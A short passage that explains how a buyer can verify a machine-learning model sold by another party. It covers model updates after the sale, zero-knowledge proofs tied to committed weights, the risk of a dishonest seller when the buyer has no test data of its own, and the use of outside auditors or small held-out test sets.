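**The model may change after the sale.** Test scores and certificates apply to one fixed model. Sellers often update the models they host, and each update requires a new proof. If the seller has committed to the weights, a zero-knowledge proof can show that an individual answer came from the committed model, but the seller has to produce a separate proof for every answer the buyer wants to check.

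**The buyer may have no independent examples.** It then can't tell whether the seller's data resemble its own population, so it has neither a test score nor any assurance that the model is close to the best. It can still read a certificate and repeat the algorithm, but it has to skip the last check, so a dishonest seller could make up all the answers and publish the resulting model. A proof of training still works without examples, but it shows only what the seller did with its own data.

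An outside auditor can supply the test data instead, but the buyer then has to trust that the auditor kept the data from the seller until the model was final, and that the data resemble the buyer's own cases. A buyer that can collect even a few hundred labelled cases of its own can run a rough held-out test without an auditor.
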